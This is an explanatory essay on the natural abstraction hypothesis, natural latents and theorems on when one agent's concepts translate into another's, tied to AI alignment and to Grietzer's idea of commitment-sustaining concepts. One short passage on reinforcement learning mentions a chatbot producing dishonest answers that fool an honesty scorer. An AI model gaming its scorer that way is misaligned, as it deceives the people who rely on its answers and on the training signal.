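# Natural abstractions and the concepts that can sustain a commitment over time

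## What natural abstractions are and why commitments raise a separate question

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the physical world has a limited set of useful high-level summaries, called natural abstractions, that very different minds will arrive at roughly the same ones, and that most ordinary human concepts, such as "tree" or "water bottle", are among them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set out the hypothesis in 2021. More recently, the philosopher Peli Grietzer has argued that some of the concepts people live by, such as kindness or mathematical excellence, are an important type of natural abstraction because they can sustain a commitment over time. Grietzer could be wrong even if Wentworth is right, so his claim needs its own evidence.

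### Information that survives at a distance

A litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, and a full description would give six numbers for each, three for its position and three for its velocity. Predicting whether its container will burst requires almost none of these numbers. The gas law PV = nRT links pressure, volume, the amount of gas and temperature (R is a constant), so any three determine the fourth.

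Chaos explains why so little is enough. In the 2022 podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gave Daniel Filan the example of billiard balls that bounce without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles any error in the angle at which a ball travels. If errors in position grow at the same pace, an error of one nanometre grows to more than ten centimetres after 27 collisions, after which the measured starting positions are useless for prediction. The total energy, however, stays the same. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a 2024 post, makes the same point about a gas. Its average energy connects its state now with its state much later, and chaos quickly wipes out everything else.

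Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, illustrate the idea with a list of singular values. Each value measures how strongly an independent pattern of variation in one place goes together with a pattern in another. The three largest are 598,000, 121 and 0.191, so nearly all of the shared variation lies along a single dimension.

Solid objects need few numbers for a different reason. Their particles move together, so six parameters give the position and orientation of a water bottle, and an open lid adds perhaps six more. "Far away" needs a careful definition. Filan asked about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the residents' heart rates. Wentworth accepted that different summaries would then matter in different directions. In his formal treatment, distance means a series of nested shells around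 a system, where the inside can affect the outside only through the shell between them. One can draw the shells along either beam.

### Three sub-claims

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three sub-claims. *Abstractability* is the claim that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. This is an empirical claim, which one could test by simulating a realistic system in detail and checking how many numbers its distant parts have in common. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth considers this claim more mathematical, since ideally one would prove theorems about which learners pick up which summaries, but he expects that it will take experiments to find out which theorems to prove. *Human compatibility* is the claim that people use these summaries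 in everyday thought and language, and it is also empirical.

The sub-claims can fail separately. The world might abstract well but allow many equally good summaries, so two minds could each compress a gas efficiently and still share no concepts for describing it. Or minds in general might converge on concepts that humans mostly lack. The claim about humans has also varied in strength. The 2021 wording, which LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page reproduces, equates the summaries "exactly" with typical human concepts, whereas Wentworth told Filan a year later that they match for the most part. The weaker version seems the more plausible one to test.

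Filan pressed Wentworth on whales, which some older texts class as fish. Wentworth replied that a whale sits at the edge of two overlapping clusters, because its body shape puts it near the fish while its genome and metabolism put it among the mammals. In a real failure, he said, people would use the same word and keep getting confused because no two of them had quite the same concept. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since boundary cases no longer count against it. Wentworth added that social pressure can turn words into bad abstractions, as in politics. If so, words for values are an obvious place to look for bad abstractions.

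*Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's programme, instead separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the Redundant Information Hypothesis, a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. This separation is useful because systems could learn similar abstractions even if that description is wrong. Wentworth conceded to Filan that his formulation, which deals only with probabilities, does not handle mathematical concepts such as "group" at all, although he considers them clearly natural.

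### Some notions from probability and machine learning

Suppose a die is equally likely to be fair or to be loaded so that it shows a six half the time, and nobody can tell which by looking. The die's type is a *latent variable*, a quantity that an observer never sees directly but that explains what the observer does see. Before the first roll, the chance of a six is one in three. If the first roll is a six, the die is more likely to be loaded, so the chance of a six on the next roll rises to five in twelve. For someone who already knows the die's type, the first roll doesn't change the chance of a six on the next. The rolls are *conditionally independent* given the latent variable, meaning that once its value is known, one roll gives no information about another.

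*Entropy* measures uncertainty, usually in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip, and also in whether this die is loaded. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits of entropy, and a coin with two heads has none. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives an example in which the entropy is small but not zero. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who had seen only the second batch would have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. Substantial uncertainty remains only if the bias is within about three percentage points of even, which is true of about 6% of the possible coins. For those coins, the uncertainty is roughly one bit.

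*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. Two rolls of the die above, recorded only as "six" or "not six", have about 0.011 bits of mutual information, and none once the type of die is known. Wentworth gives the example of a person who guesses the positions of the balls on a billiard table while someone else measures them to the nanometre. Comparing the guesses with the measurements gives the mutual information between the person and the balls, which is small.

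*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a warning from the statistician Brian Everitt about latent variables such as "verbal ability", which psychologists infer from what scores on several tests have in common. In Everitt's view, the term is shorthand for the correlations between those scores, and giving them a name does not show that there is a further thing behind them. This warning is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires only that other minds, facing the same correlations, would settle on the same shorthand.

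In a neural network, a *representation* is a pattern in the numbers the network computes between input and output. A representation of "person" would be a pattern that appears when a text names a person but not when it names a city. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes an early search for such patterns in BERT and ELMo, two language models of that time. The method was to train a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question by first choosing among unlabeled subclasses, then examine the subclasses it formed. Some tracked whether a name belonged to a person. Others, such as a split between large and small numbers, were distinctions that the standard annotations did not include.

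*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer rates a chatbot's answers for honesty, answers that seem honest will become more common, including dishonest ones that fool the scorer.

### Why shared concepts would help with alignment

People care about trees, windows and other people, but hardly at all about the quantum field fluctuations that make them up. Anyone who wants an AI system to protect a forest must therefore convey the concept "forest" to it. If the system's concepts are very different from human ones, it may have none that matches the instruction. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the system probably already has a concept close to "forest".

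Wentworth's favourite evidence that learners start with a narrow range of candidate concepts is how children pick up words. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, and a learner with no prior leanings would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to find the right one. Babies need only one or two, so they must have ruled out nearly all of the possible sortings before anyone says "apple". This is a strong argument that human learners favour some concepts over others, but a weaker argument that an AI would favour the same ones, since babies have brains much like their parents'.

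Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists two uses for a theory of shared concepts. Researchers could inspect an AI system's safety properties through the concepts it uses. They could also find whatever part of the system works like a goal and replace it with what users value, expressed in concepts the system already has. By the survey's estimate, one to ten people work on this full time.

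Both uses rely on reference, the ability to point at the right thing. A shared concept of honesty lets an engineer point to honesty, but it does not make the system honest, since a skilled liar also understands honesty very well.

### Grietzer's question about commitments

Grietzer's proposal is relevant to this gap between having a concept and living by it. In his 2025 project statement on the funding site Manifund, he starts from eudaimonia, the ancient Greek idea of active, rational flourishing, and connects it with commitment to "promoting x x-ingly", such as promoting peace peacefully or democracy democratically. He then argues that the x-s that can "materially sustain" such a commitment are "an important type of natural ...". The project's aim was to turn this idea into testable guidelines for post-training, the stage when developers shape the behaviour of a language model that has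 already learned to predict text.

*Aesthetic Commitments and Aesthetic Obligations*, a philosophy paper, defines a commitment as an intention to pursue some end, together with a second-order intention to make sure the first one survives even when desire fades or circumstances get harder. On this definition, someone committed to honesty also takes care to remain honest, for example by turning down a job in which her pay would depend on misleading customers. The word "materially" adds a requirement about effects in the world, which is roughly that honest acts must also be effective at bringing about more honesty.

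Grietzer uses "natural" more broadly than Wentworth does. His essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) lists related properties rather than giving a strict definition. Some, such as ease of learning and the tendency of separate cultures to evolve the same thing, fit Wentworth's usage well. Others, such as stability and how easily a training process can target a concept, concern whether an agent will come to act on that concept and keep doing so.

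This leaves two ways to read the proposal. On the first, any careful observer of social life would form the concept of kindness, and its power to sustain a commitment is a further fact about it. On the second, that power is part of what makes the concept natural. If kind acts reliably lead to more kind acts, then how kind a community is today carries information about what it will be like much later, and Wentworth's account picks out information that stays relevant at a distance. Kindness would persist because people keep producing it, unlike the average energy of a gas, which persists because nothing in the gas can destroy it. The second reading is more interesting but much harder to establish.

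### Three senses of "stable"

This literature often uses the word "stable", in at least three senses. A concept may be the same across agents, as when a parent and a small child apply "apple" to much the same objects. A concept may also stay the same when an agent's theory of the world changes, as temperature did through two upheavals in physics. Finally, a commitment may last under pressure over time, as when an accountant keeps her books truthful through years at a firm that rewards flattering figures. Her commitment is a disposition to act, and she could lose it while keeping the concept of a truthful account.

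Wentworth and Lorell deal with the first two senses. They ask when one agent can translate another's concepts, and when an old theory's concepts are guaranteed to carry over to a new one, as Newton's gravity does to general relativity in the appropriate limit. They answer both questions with one set of conditions on latent variables, the natural latent conditions. Grietzer's main claim about stability belongs to the third sense. He holds that reinforcement, natural selection and similar processes put constant pressure on the values of people and AI systems, and that "promote x x-ingly" is much more stable under this pressure than plain "promote x".

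The history of heat shows that many agents can share a concept that does not survive a change of theory. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, traces the concept of temperature from the first thermometers, in the early 1600s, to modern physics. The widespread view in the eighteenth century was that heat is a subtle fluid, caloric, and that temperature measures something like its density. By the 1860s physicists had identified temperature with the average energy of molecules in motion, and Ludwig Boltzmann's work on entropy later allowed a more general definition. Norsen argues that temperature remained the same concept through these changes. The concept of caloric did not survive, although chemists across Europe had shared it too.

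The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks. Norsen points out that a chemical dictionary of 1820 defined caloric simply as the agent behind the phenomena of heat, and treated the fluid as a hypothesis about it. If the word had kept that meaning, it might have carried over into later theories as well. How much carries over in general is an old dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* sets out the "pessimistic induction", the argument that since so many successful theories proved false, today's probably will too. Norsen openly sides with those who think scientific knowledge accumulates, and offers temperature as another example in their favour.

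Temperature also shows that a concept can survive changes of theory even if not everyone had it beforehand. Toddlers learn "hot" and "cold" from how things feel, which is not the same as learning temperature. After a winter night outside, a block of metal feels colder than a block of wood, although their temperatures are the same. People needed thermometers to separate temperature from felt warmth, so for most of history they lacked the concept that is now the standard example of a natural abstraction. Converging on a concept may therefore require the right instruments as well as the right kind of mind.

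People can also share a concept without staying committed to it. Everyone at the accountant's firm may agree on what a truthful report is while fewer and fewer of them write one. Conversely, a religious order can keep an elaborate rule of dress for centuries, through poverty and ridicule, though no outsider would ever have arrived at that rule independently. The order's persistence is therefore little evidence of whether the rule is a natural abstraction. Grietzer's proposal holds only if some concepts last because of what people bring about when they act on them, and agents with no common tradition can find those same concepts.

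## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

Two agents can agree on every prediction and still not share their concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob watch two rolls of the earlier die, which may be fair or loaded, and note only whether each roll is a six. Alice's model includes the die's type, which she cannot see. Bob starts with a one in three chance of a six and moves to 5/12 after seeing one, or to 7/24 after seeing anything else. Alice assigns the same probabilities, so no pair of rolls could favour one model over the other, even though nothing in Bob's model corresponds to Alice's "loaded".

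The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that theories with the same testable consequences can have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask what would rule this out for a particular concept. In their setup, one agent, Alice, cannot inspect the mind of another agent, Bob, and does not know how it works. Wentworth and Lorell look for a property of Alice's concept that she could check herself and that would guarantee a counterpart in Bob's mind.

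### Agents who agree on predictions

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a generative model, which is a probability distribution over things both can observe and over the agent's own latent variables. The observations have at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two places or two times. Alice and Bob must agree on where one part ends and the other begins, and they must give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but they may disagree about anything else.

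Each agent's latent variable must also explain the whole connection between the two parts. This is the *mediation* condition, which is the conditional independence met earlier. If Λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the latent variable, the condition is that

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ),

where the bar means "given". Alice's "type of die" meets this condition. So does "what the first roll was", which is in effect Bob's latent variable, because someone who already knows the first roll has nothing left to learn about it from the second.

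The *redundancy* condition is that one can work out Λ from either part alone. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A *natural latent* is a latent variable that meets two conditions: it can be determined from any of several parts of a system, and once it is known, those parts give no further information about one another. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the first condition with a bicycle's colour, which one can tell from any of several small patches of a picture of it. Their standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. One can determine the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once the temperature is known, distant chunks give no further information about one another.

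The type of the die fails the redundancy condition badly if each part is a single roll. Alice begins with one bit of uncertainty about the type, and one roll leaves her with 0.91 bits on average. If each part is a batch of 100 rolls, however, a fair die will show about 17 sixes per batch and a loaded one about 50, so either batch will almost certainly reveal the type. The type is then very close to a natural latent. Bob can still predict the second batch from a record of the first, without using the idea of a type. But anyone could tell the type by counting the sixes in his record.

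### Why a counterpart must exist

The core theorem generalizes what happened to Bob. Let M be any variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once its value is known, and let R be any variable that can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Then R is a function of M, so anyone who knows M could work out R.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates why this holds by picturing M as the only pipe between the two parts, so any information present at both ends must have passed through it. The exact proof is short for discrete variables.

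1. By redundancy, R = f₁(X₁) and R = f₂(X₂), so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always have the same value.
2. Fix some value m of M. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given m. Therefore f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given m as well.
3. Let p be the probability, given m, that R has some particular value r. Independence makes the probability that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal r the product p × p. But they always agree, so this is just the probability that R equals r, which is p. Hence p = p², and p is either 0 or 1.
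4. Given m, then, every possible value of R is either certain or impossible. Exactly one is certain, so m fixes R.

We can answer Alice's question by taking her latent variable as R and Bob's as M. If hers is natural, we can determine it from either part alone. Bob's mediates between the parts by assumption, so hers is then a function of his. The proof uses no other fact about how Bob thinks.

The theorem guarantees that Bob's variable determines Alice's, but not the reverse, because Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks, as his record of 100 rolls does. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, the theorem applies both ways and each variable determines the other. They can then differ only in labelling, as a temperature in Celsius differs from one in Fahrenheit. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues similarly propose that a measure of similarity between neural network representations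 should ignore any change that leaves the model's distribution unchanged.

### Two pictures with lines in common

For example, a painter has eight places on a sheet where she may draw a green line and eight where she may draw a purple one, and she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to draw each line. A second painter copies the green lines and tosses her own coins for the purple ones. Each picture contains 16 bits of information, and the two pictures share 8 of those bits.

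The pattern of green lines is a natural latent. Either picture shows the whole pattern, and once you know it, the purple lines of one picture don't help you predict those of the other. Suppose Bob connects the pictures with some other variable, such as the entire first picture, at 16 bits, or the green pattern together with the second painter's purple lines. Whatever he picks must contain the green pattern to explain the connection. Wentworth and Lorell call this property *minimality*, meaning that a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates.

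Now suppose Bob wants variables that he can read off either picture, such as the number of green lines or whether there is one in the top left corner. All such variables are functions of the green pattern, because the pattern mediates and the theorem applies again with the roles reversed. A natural latent is therefore the largest redundant variable, a property called *maximality*.

Together, the two properties make natural latents good things to name. If Alice and Bob each name the natural latents they find in the world, each can be sure that the other's model contains what the words stand for, though they still have to learn which word goes with which latent. The theory also has no criterion for whether a latent is worth having a concept of. Eight random green lines pass the test perfectly even though a concept of them would be nearly pointless, so being a natural latent is not enough to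 make something a concept that many minds would have.

### When the copy contains mistakes

Suppose the second painter gets each green place wrong with probability 0.01, either leaving out a line or adding one. She copies all eight correctly about 92% of the time. For someone who sees only her picture, the uncertainty about one place in the original is

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits,

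and for all eight it is about 0.65 bits. The pictures now share 7.35 bits instead of 8.

Alice's concept is still the first painter's green pattern. It mediates exactly between the two pictures, since the second painter's mistakes and purple lines are unrelated to the rest of the first picture. The first picture determines the pattern exactly, but the second determines it only to within 0.65 bits, so it is an approximate natural latent. The useful question is how much of it Bob could be missing.

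Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers this case too. They measure each failure in bits. The mediation error ε_med is a ceiling on I(X₁; X₂ | M), the information that one part still gives about the other once someone knows M. The redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ are ceilings on H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂), the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing one part. The conclusion is that

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

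One way to get there takes two steps. Someone who knows M and then sees X₁ has at most ε₁ bits of uncertainty left about R, so

H(R | M) ≤ I(R; X₁ | M) + ε₁.

The first term on the right is the information X₁ gives about R when M is known. This is at most the information X₁ gives about X₂ and R together, given M. X₁ gives at most ε_med bits about X₂, and once X₂ is also known, at most ε₂ bits of R remain to be learned. So the first term is at most ε_med + ε₂, and the result follows. The published proof tracks the same errors with diagrams, adding a copy of R to each part and adding that part's redundancy error to the total each time.

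For the pictures, ε_med and ε₁ are zero and ε₂ is 0.65 bits, so Bob is missing at most 0.65 of the 8 bits in Alice's concept, whatever latent variable he uses. No tighter general bound is possible here, because Bob is missing exactly 0.65 bits if his latent variable is the second picture.

The paper states the bound in a slightly looser form, ε_med + 2ε_red, using one redundancy error for both parts. In its example of Carol's coin, the redundancy error is the 0.058 bits mentioned earlier, so by the looser bound the coin's bias determines which side won the first batch of flips to within 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that the bound can be lowered to 0.058 bits, which follows immediately from keeping the two redundancy errors separate. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, so the theorem's bound is only slightly loose in this case.

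The proven error grows with the number of parts, so the guarantee is weaker when there are many. Wentworth and Lorell therefore advise grouping 1,000 rolls of a die into two batches of 500 rather than treating each roll as a part. Errors also grow with the size of the concept. A pattern of 1,000 green lines, copied as accurately as a single line, has a redundancy error of 81 bits. If Alice tolerates an error of 0.1 bits, each line qualifies as redundant by itself, but the whole pattern far exceeds her limit. It seems more sensible to judge the error relative to the size of the concept, which makes it about 8% for both a single line and the whole pattern.

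### Whether a weaker condition would do

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice's latent variable mediates and is a function of every latent variable that Bob might have. Bob's variable could be X₁ itself, since the two parts are trivially independent given X₁. So Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. It therefore satisfies the redundancy condition as well as mediation, which makes it a natural latent. If the premises hold only approximately, her variable is an approximately natural latent.

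The theorem's "only if" is weaker than it sounds, because the argument depends on a Bob who keeps raw records instead of forming concepts, and hardly any mind has enough memory to do that. If Alice knew more about Bob, for example that he had to compress his model of the world, a weaker condition on her concept might be enough to guarantee translation. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this with the phrase "absent further constraints". A concept that fails the natural latent conditions may therefore still be translatable by all realistic minds. People who argue about kindness agree on some predictions, but they also have bodies, families and needs in common, which the theorem leaves out.

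Alice's conditions can also be relaxed. The proof that R is a function of M used only the redundancy of R, so Alice could be sure of a counterpart for any quantity that one can read off both parts, even if it explains only some of the connection between the parts.

### Quantities that change slowly

The two parts can be the same system at two times. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose that after T steps, part of the state has almost certainly not changed, while the rest no longer depends on its starting value. The unchanged part is then an approximate natural latent between the state now and the state T steps later, because it can be determined from either state and nothing else about the first helps predict the second. This result is closely related to Wentworth's earlier Telephone Theorem, which describes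 the information that survives a long series of steps.

A fly in a flat with two equal rooms roams over a whole room in about ten seconds, and in any one second it has on average a 1 in 10,000 chance of going through the door. Predicting where it will be a second from now requires its exact position, so the room does not mediate between its present and future positions. After 100 seconds the fly is in the same room with probability 0.99, and its old position helps predict its new one only by showing which room it was in. The room is then a natural latent with an error of about 0.08 bits. After 10,000 seconds the chance that the fly is in its original room has fallen to 57%, so knowing that room barely helps predict where the fly is now, and the redundancy error is 0.99 bits out of a possible 1.

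This is where the theorems connect most clearly with Grietzer's proposal. The honesty of a firm's accounts might change only over years, while the details of its business change every month. The mathematics applies even if such a quantity lasts only because people keep restoring it. The natural latent between the firm now and the firm in five years would also have to include the building, the debts and most of the staff, since they carry over. Honesty would be one redundant part of that latent, which is enough for the theorem. Any agent's model that fully explained the connection between the firm now and the firm later would contain the information about its honesty somewhere.

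That conclusion depends on honesty being persistent and visible at both times, which must be established by studying firms, since the theorem does not show it. The theorem also does not distinguish honesty from other features that change slowly, such as a habit of flattering the chairman.

### When there is no natural latent

Natural latents do not always exist, and exact ones are rare. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post, illustrates why with a table. The table has a row for each possible value of X₁ and a column for each possible value of X₂, and each cell contains the probability of that combination. An exact natural latent exists only if the table breaks up into separate blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent inside each block. The natural latent is then the label of the block.

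For the two pictures with perfect copying, the table has 65,536 rows and as many columns. It splits into 256 blocks, one for each green pattern. Once the second painter can make mistakes, any green pattern could have come out as any other, so every cell has a nonzero probability and the 256 blocks merge into one. The exact natural latent therefore disappears as soon as errors are possible, however unlikely. Since nearly all real measurements contain some error, the approximate theorems are the ones that matter in practice.

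Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that three crude candidates are always available, so one can count on an approximation at least as good as the best of them. One is a constant, which is perfectly redundant because it carries no information, but its mediation error is all the information that the parts share. The other two are a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂, which mediate perfectly but have a redundancy error equal to whatever the other part fails to reveal. The best of the three is good when the parts are nearly independent or nearly identical, but can be poor in between. For a single green line that the second painter gets wrong 11% of the time, all three candidates have an error of half a bit, while the concept contains only one bit.

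The three candidates can also be misleading. In the original pictures, which contain no mistakes, each candidate has an error of 8 bits, even though the green pattern is a natural latent with zero error.

A natural latent can also fail to exist because the information lies in the combination of the parts. Someone who sees two coins can tell whether they match, but neither coin alone gives any hint of it. Some normative concepts seem to have this form. Whether a builder kept her promise depends on both what she promised and what she did, and neither shows it by itself. Larger parts can help, as they did with the die. Any one year of the builder's promises and deeds together might well reveal how reliable she is. Reliability could then be a natural latent between one year and the next, even though whether she kept a promise would not be one between her words and her deeds. But the theorem applies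 to reliability only if the agents first agree to divide the world into years of somebody's conduct, which is already a fairly sophisticated way of looking at it.

### Latents with noise in them, and a proof that failed

The redundancy condition has a stricter and a looser version. The strict version, which the theorems above use, requires that each part fix the value of Λ. In the looser one, as *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* explains it, any one part need only give about as much information about Λ as all the parts together. For two parts the looser condition is that

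I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≈ 0 and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≈ 0,

whereas the strict one is that H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0. Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent *deterministic* if it meets the strict condition and *stochastic* if it meets the looser one. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic.

A reader's comment under the 2025 post gives an everyday example. On a cold morning, the bathroom mirror may be foggy and a person may have goose pimples. If we know the temperature, the mirror gives no further information about the skin. The skin also adds almost no information about the temperature once we know whether the mirror is foggy. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, even though neither sign reveals the exact temperature. The matching deterministic latent is coarser: whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog. Another reader noted that the example works only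 if goose pimples and fog start at about the same temperature.

Stochastic latents are useful because they are relatively easy to find. One can search a data set for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. But they do not translate between agents. For example, the green pattern together with the result of Alice's private coin toss is a stochastic natural latent between the two pictures, and Bob cannot recover the toss. Wentworth and Lorell have tightened their standard accordingly. In their March 2025 draft, they asked when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of another's, and in the September version they ask when one agent's latents are a function of the other's.

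In the exact case, every stochastic natural latent has a deterministic one close by, since one can discard the noise and keep the block label. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for the approximate case in April 2025, and in August they published what they believed was a proof. Harwood and his collaborator Jeremy Gillen worked through it, hoping to improve the bound, and after about twenty hours found an error. One step replaced the latent variable with a fresh random draw based on one part alone, which was supposed to raise the error by no more than a small multiple. They found counterexamples, which Lorell helped them strengthen until the error grew without limit.

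The failure of the proof did not refute the conjecture. Harwood and Gillen also looked for counterexamples to the conjecture itself, and reported in January 2026 that the highest ratio they could find between the best deterministic error and the best stochastic error was about 1.82. It occurs when X₁ and X₂ are two fair coins that agree 89% of the time, as in the example of the green line that comes out wrong in 11% of copies. Tens of hours of automated search over slightly larger cases turned up no higher ratio.

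They were right about the conjecture. A notice at the top of the 2025 post now withdraws the old proof and links to a new one, which Lorell published in August 2026 after about a month's work with language models. The proof checker Lean has verified it. There is a constant C such that, for any two parts with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times that of any stochastic latent. The total error is the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. Lorell's first value for C was 1,771, and others have since lowered it to 96 and extended the result to any number of parts. Examples show that C cannot be lower than 1.948.

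A constant of 96 is too large to be much help in practice. The empty latent is always available, and its total error is the information that the parts share, which is 7.35 bits for the eight green lines with 1% mistakes. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement over having no concept at all only if Alice starts from a stochastic latent with a total error below about 0.08 bits. If the true constant is near 2, as the searches suggest, the conversion would add very little error.

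The theorem cannot be strengthened to guarantee a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has redundancy errors at most a fixed multiple larger. The earlier example of a single green line, copied with occasional mistakes, gives a counterexample. A stochastic latent that records the line with probability 1/100, and is otherwise blank, mediates slightly better than a constant and has a hundredth of the redundancy error of a full record. A deterministic latent that mediates better than a constant must have at least the redundancy error of a full record, which is a hundred times as large. Lowering the probability that the stochastic latent records the line makes this ratio as large as one likes.

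None of this affects the translation theorems of September 2025, because they assume the strict redundancy condition and don't use the step that failed.

### Agents who only nearly agree

The assumption that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the two parts is more troublesome. Real agents have seen different things, so at best their predictions are close. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that close predictions don't guarantee close natural latents under the measure of closeness that the rest of the theory uses.

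The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which is the average amount of evidence, in bits, that data from one distribution provide against a rival distribution. In the counterexample, a communication line carries a million random bits. Alice is nearly certain that the line is perfect, so its output matches its input, while Bob is nearly certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each allows a chance of 1 in 2^50, about one in 10^15, that the other is right.

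Because of that small concession, the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Their natural latents, however, have almost nothing in common. Alice's is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty, since for him there is no connection to explain. Both are natural to within about a billionth of a bit.

This may not be a defect. One reader of the post argued in the discussion that Alice and Bob ought to have different concepts because, as far as they can tell, they live in very different worlds. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep the two hypotheses apart and form concepts within each, instead of looking for one concept to suit the mixture. Alice and Bob's disagreement would also be short-lived. A single wrong bit would convert Alice to Bob's view, and watching 60 bits arrive intact would take Bob from near certainty that the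 line was useless to odds of about 1,000 to 1 that it worked.

The counterexample therefore matters most before the agents have had a chance to look. That is a problem for a person who relies on sharing a concept with an AI system, because they will care most about unfamiliar situations, where past agreement is the only evidence available. The post considers some repairs, including choosing a different measure of closeness and requiring natural latents to be robust to new evidence. Adding a tiny chance of noise to Alice's latent and a tiny chance of content to Bob's can make the latents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the line, although they still differ by a million bits in how much information they usually carry. When the post appeared, nobody had shown that this works beyond the one example.

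### Whether a learner would find the concept

These results show what one could work out from Bob's latent variable in principle. They do not imply that Bob has learned the natural latent as a separate concept, or that he ever will. Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitive reasons to expect it. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel does best to send the smallest variable sufficient for the prediction, which by minimality is the natural latent. A system that must not depend too much on any single input will tend to track information that several inputs share, and by maximality the natural latent contains all of that information. They also cite signs that separately trained neural networks converge on similar representations, but this is evidence about the networks and does not follow from the theorems.

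The first reason seems stronger, since every physical mind has limited space. But it still leaves a learner with many concepts to choose from, because almost any collection of similar things has its own natural latent. Dogs have one, and so do grey dogs with three legs. A mind with room for a few hundred thousand concepts must leave out nearly all of them, and it will presumably keep those relevant to its goals. Two agents with different goals could therefore end up with different vocabularies, even if every word in each could in principle be translated.

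A translation that is possible in principle may also be infeasible in practice, because the theorem puts no limit on how hard it is to compute Alice's concept from Bob's variable. Suppose Bob stores the first picture encrypted with a key fixed in advance. The stored version still completely determines the green pattern, so the entropy of the pattern given Bob's variable is zero, as the theorem requires. But without the key, Alice might need longer than the age of the universe to find the pattern.

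## Other mathematical accounts of shared concepts

Wentworth tried other definitions of abstraction before he and Lorell arrived at natural latents. He first defined abstractions as the information that survives a long chain of steps, and then as the information that many parts of a system contain. Two reviews in 2023 criticised this work, and later theorems have resolved some of the objections. Sam Eisenstat has developed a theory called condensation, which deals with whole systems of concepts instead of one concept at a time. Santiago Cifuentes has studied models that include the effects of actions.

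### What survives a long chain

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and the final version is usually nonsense. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) treats the physical world as a line of this kind. Heat from a toaster, for example, reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air. In the argument that follows, M₀ is the original message and Mₙ is the version after n steps.

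1. Each version depends only on the one before it, so the information that Mₙ gives about M₀ can never increase with n.
2. This information cannot fall below zero either, so if it is finite to begin with, it must level off.
3. Once it has levelled off, each further step loses almost nothing. Any information that is still there must therefore pass almost perfectly from one step to the next.

A small loss at each step can remove almost all the information over a long enough chain. Suppose the message is one bit and each player gets it wrong 1% of the time. After one step, 0.92 bits of information about the original remain. After ten steps 0.56 bits remain, and after a hundred, 0.013.

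When information about M₀ is perfectly conserved, some function of Mₙ always has the same value as some function of Mₙ₊₁, and these functions contain everything that Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ reveal about M₀. Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint. In a sealed box of gas, the constraints are that the energy, the volume and the number of molecules don't change.

A reader commented under the post that the mathematics was "pretty tautological". The function in the proof is the probability distribution that someone would give to M₀ after seeing Mₙ, which is of course all anyone needs to predict M₀. The rest of the theorem amounts to the fact that a finite amount of information cannot keep shrinking by a fixed amount. This description seems fair. People want a theory of abstraction to give them a way to find quantities like temperature in an unfamiliar system, and the theorem doesn't provide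 one.

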